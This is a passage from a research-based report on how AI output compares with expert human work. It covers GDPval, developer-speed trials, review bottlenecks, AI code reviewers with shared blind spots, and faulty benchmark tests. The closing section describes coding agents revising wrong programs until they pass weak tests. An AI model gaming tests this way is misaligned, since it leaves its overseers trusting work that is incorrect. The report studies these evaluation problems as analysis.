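The broadcasters did not collect journalists' answers to the same questions and grade them blind, so there is no human figure to compare with the 45% for AI assistants. Maier (2005) sent stories from 14 American newspapers to people who had been sources for them, and they found errors in 61% of the stories. That figure can't be used to rank journalists against AI assistants, because people reading about their own work will notice errors such as a wrong job title, which the broadcasters' graders would probably not have counted as a significant problem.

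### Blind comparisons of professional work

A fairer method is to give people and AI the same assignment. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), an early large experiment of this kind, studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked alone while others could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that the researchers considered within GPT-4's ability, consultants who could use it completed about 12% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work.

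The researchers also gave the consultants a business problem that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. The consultants had a spreadsheet and interview notes, and needed the notes to see what was misleading about the numbers. About 84% of those without AI reached the correct answer, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about which tasks current models would fail. It does show that people may not notice when they are using AI for a task it can't do.

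*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, recruited professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to write tasks based on their own jobs. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work by a human expert. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results come from 220 of them.

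To score a model, the researchers give another expert in the same occupation the request, the files and two or more unlabeled versions of the finished work. The expert ranks the versions and explains the ranking, which takes over an hour per comparison. The model's main score is the share of comparisons in which graders rated its work at least as good as the human expert's. The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because graders may recognize an AI system's style. OpenAI's models used many dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

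The table below gives the best result from the original study, the score that Fortune (2025) reported for GPT-5.2, and the scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5.5.

| Model | As good as the human expert or better |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

Small gaps in this table probably mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power than the standard GPT-5.5, scored slightly lower, at 82.3%. OpenAI's newest models have no directly comparable scores. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, OpenAI used GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. IBTimes UK reports that the model scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on that test.

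The 84.9% score counts how often the AI version won or tied, not how often it was correct. If both versions of a budget contain the same mistake, the AI version can still win or tie, and a correct document can lose because it looks worse. In the original study, GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly, but Claude Opus 4.1 was stronger on layout and formatting and had the higher overall score. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work and its formatting more carefully, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Human graders also disagreed about quality, with two graders giving the same verdict only 71% of the time.

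To measure how bad the failures were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks where it had lost to the human expert. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could have used the work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The "catastrophic" ratings, about 3% of the total, were for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23% of the ratings, the new grader thought GPT-5's version was better than the human expert's.

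GPT-5 won about 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If the rated failures were typical, at most about 18% of all its work was unfit for use, and at most about 2% was dangerously wrong. Those figures matter more to many employers than the win rate. But the researchers did not have the human experts' worst work rated on the same scale, so GPT-5's rate of serious failures can't be compared with a human rate. The figures also can't safely be applied to newer models. GPT-5.5 loses much less often than GPT-5 did, but developers may have fixed the easy failures first, such as bad formatting, so serious errors could make up a larger share of the failures that remain.

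The tasks also leave little room for answering the wrong question, because the requests explain most of what the expert needs to know. Real requests are often vaguer. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. Anna's tax question is difficult for the same reason.

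Expert review takes up much of the time that AI saves. On average, a human expert needed 404 minutes to do one of the 220 tasks and 109 minutes to review an AI version, while GPT-5 needed less than five minutes to do the task. If the expert reviews GPT-5's version and redoes the task in the 61% of cases where it falls short, the average time is about 360 minutes (5 for the AI, 109 for the review and 246 for redoing the work), only about 11% less than doing everything by hand. A model that fell short less often would save more time. The calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge can be very large in some fields.

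Because expert grading is slow, some researchers who use the GDPval tasks replace the experts with an AI judge. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, uses a Gemini model as the judge. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automatic grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other. But an AI judge may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own, and testing more tasks would not remove that bias.

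Other benchmarks give much lower scores. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the best model scores 12% on tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. This is consistent with the GDPval results, because GDPval compares the AI with a person, while *GDPx* uses different, deliberately difficult tasks. How good a score of 12% is depends on how well experts would do on the same tasks.

### Data analysis and research

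Data analysis is harder to grade than most professional work, because competent people can reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same records from professional soccer and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and nine did not. A grader who had only a report from one of the twenty would have marked an AI system wrong for agreeing with the nine. A good comparison of AI and human analysts would therefore need several human analyses of the same data.

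Research is harder still, because the researcher also has to decide which data and experiments would answer the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent the central question of each paper and asked it to write its own paper. The agent could not look up the findings because the originals were not public. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

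The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question it had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, additional money for computing, and full internet access. It did all the engineering without help, except that the researchers had to repair one fault in the surrounding software. It reviewed the literature, fixed problems on its rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Before the test, nearly all the colleagues the researchers surveyed had expected it to get stuck on technical errors.

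The human graders rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They criticized the choice of data and experiments, the lack of original findings and the dense writing.

For one of the questions, the agent had to find a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differ from what it was built to handle. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The failures were real, but they could not support a claim about signals the agent had not tried.

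A check for invented results would not have caught this. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and records and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents often gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. When one result seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. It also provided code to reproduce every result in its papers, but someone could run that code and confirm every number even if the paper didn't answer the question.

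The agent had instructions to get reviews from other AI systems, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer warned that the failure of six signals did not rule out others, and it never recommended acceptance in any round. The agent needed to run new experiments, but it mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the AI reviewer may not have been a good judge of research. It rejected two bad papers, but it might have rejected good ones too.

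The graders may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The researchers acknowledge this but consider the papers clearly bad, and they released the material from one of the two projects so that others can judge. They also repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software for running the agent, and saw nearly all the same failures.

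The results are good evidence that these agents failed at two difficult projects, but two projects are far too few to estimate an error rate. The results also don't show how often human researchers would fail under the same conditions, because nobody graded human papers in the same exercise and no human team tried to answer either question in six days. The original researchers had spent months on their projects. Ordinary peer review would not provide a reliable baseline either, since two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

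## What faster production does to review and to errors

When AI can produce a piece of work in minutes, most of the remaining time goes to checking and correcting it. On the GDPval tasks, experts took more than twenty times as long to review GPT-5's work as GPT-5 took to produce it. A team that speeds up only production may therefore save less time than it expects. It may also release more errors, even if each piece is as good as before.

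### Time per accepted piece

A simple formula gives the working time behind each piece of work that a team accepts:

time per accepted piece = producing + reviewing + (share sent back × time to redo)

The time to redo a piece includes reviewing it again. The table applies the formula to a small program change, with invented times in minutes.

| | Producing | Reviewing | Share sent back | Time to redo | Total |
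|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 120 | 20 | 10% | 60 | 146 |
| With AI, easy to review | 30 | 30 | 20% | 60 | 72 |
| With AI, hard to review | 30 | 62 | 45% | 120 | 146 |

When the AI's code is easy to review, the total time falls by half, even though reviewers take longer and send back twice as many changes. Code that is hard to review is still produced four times as fast as by hand, but it saves no time overall, because reviewers need an hour to work out what each change does and developers spend two hours on each one that comes back.

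*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) cites a study of 567 pull requests by Claude Code in which people revised 45.1% of the ones that were eventually merged. Some of those revisions may have taken only a minute, so the percentage doesn't show how much time people spent on them.

The formula assumes that a piece is sent back at most once. If redone work fails at the same rate as new work, the average number of redos per piece is s/(1 − s), where s is the share sent back. This makes little difference when s is 10%. When s is 45%, the average is 0.82 redos per piece instead of 0.45, and the total in the last row rises from 146 to 190 minutes, well above the time the work takes by hand.

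The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers miss, although one such error can outweigh all the time saved. A team can improve its figure by reviewing carelessly, because careless reviewers finish sooner and send less work back.

### Trials that timed developers

Randomized trials are the best way to find out whether AI saves time overall, because they randomly assign who uses it, or on which tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known one and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on large open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. They could use AI only on tasks chosen at random. They predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still estimated that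 it had made them about 20% faster.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite at Google a year earlier. Among 96 engineers given the same complex task, those with AI finished about 21% faster, although the margin of error was large. The two results don't necessarily conflict. METR's developers knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help and may have been quicker to see what was wrong with the AI's code.

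Both trials tested tools from 2024 and early 2025, so their results are dated. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and that the new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. METR had also cut pay from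 $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

Surveys give much higher figures. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial had been wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. Because of that error, self-reports are weak evidence for a threefold speedup.

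### The same error rate on more work

Total errors equal the number of pieces of work times the error rate. If a team still reverts 2% of its changes after going from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000, it will have 40 reverts a month instead of 20. A manager who tracks only the percentage won't see that the people who handle the failures have twice as much to do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studies a mid-sized business software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The firm paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. It gave outside researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

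The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design, comparing developers whose AI use changed with colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had increased a developer's output by a factor of 1.46 by April 2026. However, developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and two stricter methods gave smaller average effects that could be due to chance.

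The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Output rose by about 44% in projects created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's early finding that AI did not speed up work on mature projects.

The share of pull requests merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. The researchers estimate that by April 2026, AI use had multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.8 but their reverts by only 1.4. The company as a whole opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, partly because more developers were active. Since the revert share fell only slightly, the total number of reverts probably more than doubled.

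These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They are weaker evidence that quality held steady, because not every error leads to a revert. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.1 for new features. The researchers had no access to the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

Some of the same researchers had found a similar pattern in open-source projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, with changes in 1,380 similar projects that did not. Most of the adoptions took place between August 2024 and March 2025. After adoption, developers added about 29% more lines of code per month on average, but the gain was statistically significant only in the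 first two months. Warnings from static analysis tools rose by 30%, and complexity, a measure of how hard the code's logic is to follow, rose by 42%. Both measures stayed high.

More code produces more warnings. When He and colleagues adjusted for the size of each project, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. The projects had more possible faults because they had more code, but their developers still had to deal with them. Complexity, however, remained about 9% higher after the adjustment.

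The researchers also found that projects grew more slowly after warnings or complexity increased, which suggests that fast production can slow later work. But they estimated that these increases were much too small to cancel Cursor's effect on speed. They think many developers may have tried Cursor enthusiastically, become frustrated and stopped using it. Their data can't confirm this, because a project's configuration files show that someone set up Cursor but not how much anyone used it.

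### When review becomes the bottleneck

At the company that doubled its output, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by relying on automated review, which is usually an AI system that reads the change and comments on it.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
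|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that a person approved without a comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment.

Reviewers probably had a fixed amount of time for close reading and approved the remaining pull requests quickly. If they had kept their old standards, the number of pull requests they commented on should have risen with their workload, unless the code had become much better. Some approvals without comment may still have come from reviewers who read the change closely and found nothing to say.

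Close review also became slower. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The average developer might not have noticed, because more and more changes skipped close review and merged quickly. AI-labeled pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of the same size by the same author in the same month.

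Delays like these can grow much faster than the workload. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten changes a day, and the changes arrive at irregular times. In the standard textbook model of a queue, a change spends an average of 1/(10 − a) days waiting and under review, where a is the number of changes that arrive per day. With five arrivals a day, the reviewer is busy half the time and the average is a fifth of a day. The average rises to a full day with nine arrivals and to two days with nine and a half. If the team doubles its output from five changes a day to ten, the backlog keeps growing.

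Alenezi simulated a team of eight developers in more detail, from writing code to repairing failures after release. When AI increased the number of changes, delivery time fell by 13% if reviewers had spare capacity and rose if they didn't. In a simulated team with weak testing and review, AI-written code led to more frequent releases, but all the additional releases were unplanned repairs. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, including that developers always have more work to start, so they show how a bottleneck could arise but not how often one does.

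Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked for bottlenecks in data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026). They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
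|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step toward the user. The researchers attribute this to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing pull requests. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two count equally, that corresponds to

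output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where code, effort and output all start at 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and tripling it raises output by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise output by only 26%, because human effort would still hold it back.

Some of the drop from commits to releases may come from developers putting more changes into each release, rather than from a bottleneck. But Demirer and colleagues also found that, in four app marketplaces, the number of new apps had increased while their total use in the first three months had not. They can't tell whether many of the new apps are poor or users take a long time to find the good ones. They also have no data on software that companies write for their own use, where AI might be more valuable.

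### What a spot check can show

People who can't read everything usually check a sample. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how useful such a check is as the work gets longer. Suppose a report makes ten factual claims, two of them false, and a reader picks five at random to check. The reader misses both false claims if they are among the five left unchecked, which has a probability of 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. If the report has 80 claims, two of them false, and the reader still checks five, the probability of missing both is 75/80 × 74/79, or 88%.

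The reader does the same amount of work in both cases but learns much less from checking the longer report. Suppose half of all reports have no false claims and the other half have two. If a ten-claim report passes the check, the reader's confidence that it has no false claims rises from 50% to 82%. If an 80-claim report passes, it rises only to 53%. But 94% of the 80-claim reports pass, compared with 61% of the ten-claim reports, so a manager who judges quality by the pass rate would think the longer reports were better.

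To reach at least 80% confidence, the reader has to check five claims out of ten, or 40 out of 80. So when errors are few, checking has to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the work. If AI makes reports eight times as long and nobody gets more time to check them, readers lose most of the assurance a spot check gave them.

The calculation assumes that the number of errors stays the same as the report grows. If instead one claim in five is false at any length, confidence after a successful check falls only from 82% to 76% as the report grows. Spot checks are therefore weakest on long work that is nearly all correct. A more accurate AI system still helps the reader, because it produces more reports with no errors and so lets the reader start with more confidence.

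Bańka and Chudziak also assume that the reader picks claims at random and always recognizes a false one. An experienced reader might do better by going straight to the claims that look doubtful or matter most, while a tired reader might do worse by accepting a false claim even after checking it.

### Attention when errors are rare

Long before coding agents existed, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Her first irony, as summarized in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), is that a more advanced control system makes the operator's contribution more crucial. According to Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest. People then spend much of their time watching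 the system and have to take over when it fails, and losing the easy parts of their job can make the hard parts harder.

A programmer who writes a change learns how the surrounding code works. If an agent writes it, the programmer has to judge the result without having learned this. The agent may also have avoided the obvious mistakes, leaving only the ones that are hard to see.

Reviewers get little reward for looking carefully when faults are rare. Suppose each review takes half an hour and a careful reviewer catches every fault. On average, the reviewer will find one every two and a half hours if 20% of changes are faulty, but only every 50 hours if 1% are. At the 1% rate, someone who skims and approves every change will be right 99% of the time and may not learn about the mistakes for months.

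In two experiments described earlier, consultants using GPT-4 and law students using o1-preview let through AI errors that they could have found. Neither experiment shows why. The participants might have trusted the AI too much, or lacked the time or knowledge to check its work.

Neither experiment tested whether fluent writing or a record of good work makes people less watchful. To find out, researchers could plant the same errors in polished and rough versions of a document, show them to some reviewers after a long run of correct work and to others after a mixed one, and count how many errors each group caught. Evidence from real projects is only suggestive. Alenezi cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which AI pull requests repeated more code and reused less existing code than human ones, yet reviewers responded to them more positively. One would expect this if neat code made weaknesses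 harder to notice, but it doesn't prove that the reviewers missed anything.

Human reviews of agent pull requests in open-source projects may be becoming more common but more superficial. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, cite a study by Yu and colleagues which found that individual reviewers of these pull requests approve more and comment less over time. The reviewers may be paying less attention, or they may have learned which changes are safe. In their own GitHub data, Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward the rate for human pull requests, which was steady at about 14%.

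The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. That developer knows what the change is for, but is unlikely to notice if the request itself was mistaken. Agent changes have a higher rate of independent review than human changes if these developers count as independent reviewers, and a lower rate if they don't.

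### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

Some programmers argue that human review is no longer necessary, because AI reviewers can be added as fast as AI authors. An AI reviewer can read every line of a long change and all 80 claims in a report, rather than a sample, and it doesn't get bored after a hundred good changes. At the company that doubled its output, automated review grew from 19% to 84% of pull requests while the revert rate stayed flat, as one would expect if AI reviewers were doing the job well.

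It is also what one would expect if AI reviewers let through serious defects that nobody had noticed yet. AI review can replace human review only if the reviewer catches the author's errors, which requires that the two not share the same blind spots. An AI reviewer working from the four-year rule, for example, would approve the one-line leap-year function however carefully it read the code, so a second review by the same model would add nothing.

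Overlap in the defects that reviewers miss matters more as a team adds reviewers. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 defects, and each AI reviewer alone catches 70. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, each new reviewer catches 70% of the remaining defects. If instead 20 of the defects come from a misunderstanding that every reviewer shares, each reviewer misses those 20 and catches 70 of the other 80.

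| Number of AI reviewers | Defects left if mistakes are unrelated | Defects left with 20 shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 21 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 |

The two cases look identical with one reviewer, but with three, nearly seven times as many defects remain when the reviewers share blind spots, and a hundred more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't remove them. A benchmark that reports only how many defects an AI reviewer catches alone can't distinguish the two cases. A team needs to know how many defects the AI reviewer catches that the author and the other reviewers missed.

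AI reviewers can catch mistakes that the author missed. In the research-paper experiment described earlier, an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper caught the agent's unjustified conclusion. It may have helped that the reviewer had not followed the reasoning that led to the mistake.

A team can try to reduce the overlap by using a model from a different developer as the reviewer, although models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. It can show the reviewer the original request but not the author's explanation, so the reviewer has to work out independently what the change should do. It can also add a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as comparing the leap-year function's results with a published calendar.

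Human reviewers can also share an author's blind spot. Many people, for example, would accept the four-year rule. A human review adds most when the reviewer knows something the author and the AI reviewer don't, such as what the customer meant by the request or how a similar change failed last year. A reviewer who skims the change and approves it adds much less, though the company's records would count both as human reviews.

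## What a passed test shows and what it leaves open

A piece of work can pass any number of tests on sample inputs and still be wrong, but a single failed test can show that it is wrong. The one-line leap-year function passed three tests, which left almost all other years untested, and its wrong answer for 1900 shows that it is incorrect.

This asymmetry limits what testing can settle. In *Decided or Open?*, Nafis (2026) compared programs that choose which of several candidate bug fixes to show a developer. In one comparison, the two programs would have tied if every fix of unknown quality had been wrong. Tests could only show that more of those fixes were wrong, so they could never establish a difference between the two programs, even after three rounds that took 34.7 hours of computing. Rerunning the developer's own fix settled the question in 0.8 hours because it gave evidence that a fix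 was right.

A failed test shows that the work is wrong only if the expected result is right and the software running the test records the outcome correctly. Language models sometimes reproduce a developer's fix exactly, and these copies should pass. In one archive of test results, Nafis found that 33.5% of GPT-4's copies appeared as failures, compared with 2.5% of another model's copies for the same bugs. Passes can also be invalid. Wu and colleagues describe an older study in which some of the repairs were to the programming language PHP. The tests ran on the repaired version of PHP, so a faulty repair could distort its own test results.

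### How much confidence a pass adds

How far a pass should raise confidence depends on two numbers. Let p be the chance that the work is correct before anyone tests it, and b the chance that wrong work passes. If correct work always passes, then

P(correct given pass) = p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose 50 of 100 pieces of work are correct, and the tests let through all of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 60 pieces pass, and 50 of those, or 83%, are correct. If the tests let through only 5% of the wrong ones, 95% of the work that passes is correct.

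| Correct before testing | Correct after a pass, b = 20% | Correct after a pass, b = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% |

Passing the same tests is much weaker evidence that work is correct when the task is hard, because agents get more hard tasks wrong. If a team moves its agents to harder tasks and keeps equally strict tests, a larger share of the changes that pass will be faulty.

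Few teams know b for their tests, and the number of tests is a poor guide to it. The leap-year fault affects only three years in 400, so 100 tests, each on a year picked at random from a long span, will all miss it 47% of the time (0.9925 to the power of 100). Passing all 100 would raise a 50% chance that the code is correct to only 68%. A tester would need about 400 random years to have a 95% chance of catching the fault.

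Another common measure, coverage (the share of the code that the tests run), doesn't help here either. The function's logic fits on one line, so a test for 2023 alone gives full coverage.

### Ways to find what the tests miss

In mutation testing, a tool evaluates a test suite by making a small, deliberate change to the program's code, such as replacing one number with another, and running the tests again. If a test fails, the suite has caught the altered version, called a mutant. If every test passes, the suite may not be checking that part of the program's behavior.

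In the leap-year function, changing 4 to 2 makes every even year a leap year. This mutant still gives the right answers for 2023, 2024 and 2000, so it survives the original tests. Adding a test for 2022, which is even but not a leap year, catches it. Changing 4 to 8 instead produces a mutant that survives even with the 2022 test added, because 2024 and 2000 are both divisible by 8, but a test for 2020 catches it.

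The suite now has five tests and is clearly better, but the function still passes all of them and is still wrong for 1900. Mutation testing doesn't expose this fault because it only alters existing code, and the function lacks the century rule. Mutation testing would reveal the missing test for 1900 only after someone had added that rule. The tool could then delete the rule, and all five tests would still pass, which would show the tester the gap.

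This is a serious limitation for AI-written code, which often has missing pieces. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to solve problems in open-source Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the official tests, and in 76 of those failures the agent had left out something the task required.

Property-based testing can expose a missing rule. The tester writes a property, a statement that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to look for one that breaks it. For example, any 400 consecutive years should contain 97 leap years. The one-line function gives 100, so the first input exposes the fault. But the function would pass a test that only checks whether the pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years. The tester still has to choose a property that fails when the code reflects the author's misunderstanding.

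Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for differences, so nobody has to work out the expected results by hand. If a function treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, comparing it with a correct calendar program for every year from 1601 to 2000 would show disagreements for 1700, 1800 and 1900. But two programs can agree because they share an error. Excel also treats 1900 as a leap year, so comparing the function's answer for that year with Excel's would not reveal the mistake.

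An AI-written change that behaves differently from the human fix isn't necessarily wrong either. The human fix can behave in ways that nobody asked for, and the AI-written change may be just as good. PatchDiff, a study summarized by Wu and colleagues, examined 877 AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. Running all the projects' available tests exposed 68 faulty changes. Differential testing against the original human fixes flagged 260 changes, including 215 that the projects' tests had not caught. The researchers inspected 77 of the flagged changes by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

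### Coding benchmarks with faulty tests

Benchmarks are useful for studying weak tests because many AI systems attempt the same tasks and researchers can reexamine the results later. In the SWE-bench family, a system receives a project's code and a description of a problem. The benchmark then runs tests on the system's solution, most of them taken from the original human fix.

*UTBoost* (2025) used AI to generate additional tests and found 36 tasks whose original tests were insufficient. On the affected tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version, 170 of the 599 AI-written changes that had passed the original tests (28%) failed the new ones. In SWE-bench Verified, 92 of 584 (16%) failed. The two versions share some tasks. These rates apply only to tasks with known gaps in their tests, so they don't show how much of the overall benchmark score was wrong.

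In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. They had an AI agent look for requirements that each passing attempt might violate and write tests for them, rather than strengthening each task's tests once. They kept a test only if the benchmark's own solution passed it. If the attempt failed a kept test, a second AI agent judged whether the task had actually required what the test checked.

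Of 4,487 attempts that had passed, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one valid new test. The rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, where only 28 attempts had passed. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators had written tests from scratch to avoid weak ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean their effort failed. The published counts allow an estimate of b for the three benchmarks with the most attempts, if we assume that every failed attempt was wrong and every attempt that passed the new tests was right.

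| Benchmark | Attempts that were correct (p) | Wrong attempts that passed (b) | Passing attempts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 36% | 24% | 29% |
| DeepSWE | 26% | 27% | 44% |

By this estimate, the three sets of tests let through similar shares of wrong work. A pass on DeepSWE is weaker evidence that the work is correct, mainly because fewer of the attempts were correct. The comparison is rough, since the benchmarks did not all test the same models. The verdicts also come from AI agents, although anyone can rerun the tests behind them.

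The estimate assumes that correct work always passes, and OpenAI's audits give reason to doubt that. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported on an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of these tests required a particular implementation that the problem description never mentioned. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, but it would still be about 16% if every other problem was sound.

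OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were also broken. In one review, AI agents found 200 broken tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment. In another, software engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict or enforced requirements missing from the task, while others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, weak tests were the problem the engineers chose most often.

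Strengthening tests can make them reject correct solutions. The SWE-ABS project added tests to SWE-bench Verified. According to Wu and colleagues, its researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests required incidental details of the human solution. The researchers had to revise or remove those tests before using the rest.

Once correct work can fail, the formula needs a third number, a, the chance that correct work passes:

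P(correct given pass) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

With p = 0.5, b = 0.2 and a = 0.8, a pass gives 80% confidence that the work is correct, slightly less than before. Failures change more, because 20% of the work that fails is now correct. A team that discards all failing work will throw away some good work, and an agent told to keep revising until the tests pass may turn a correct program into a wrong one.

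### When passing the tests becomes the goal

Passing tests is weaker evidence that work is correct when an agent has revised the work until it passed. Suppose a test suite lets through 5% of wrong programs, and an agent tries 20 different wrong programs. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. An agent's revisions aren't independent, but more attempts still create more chances for a wrong program to pass.

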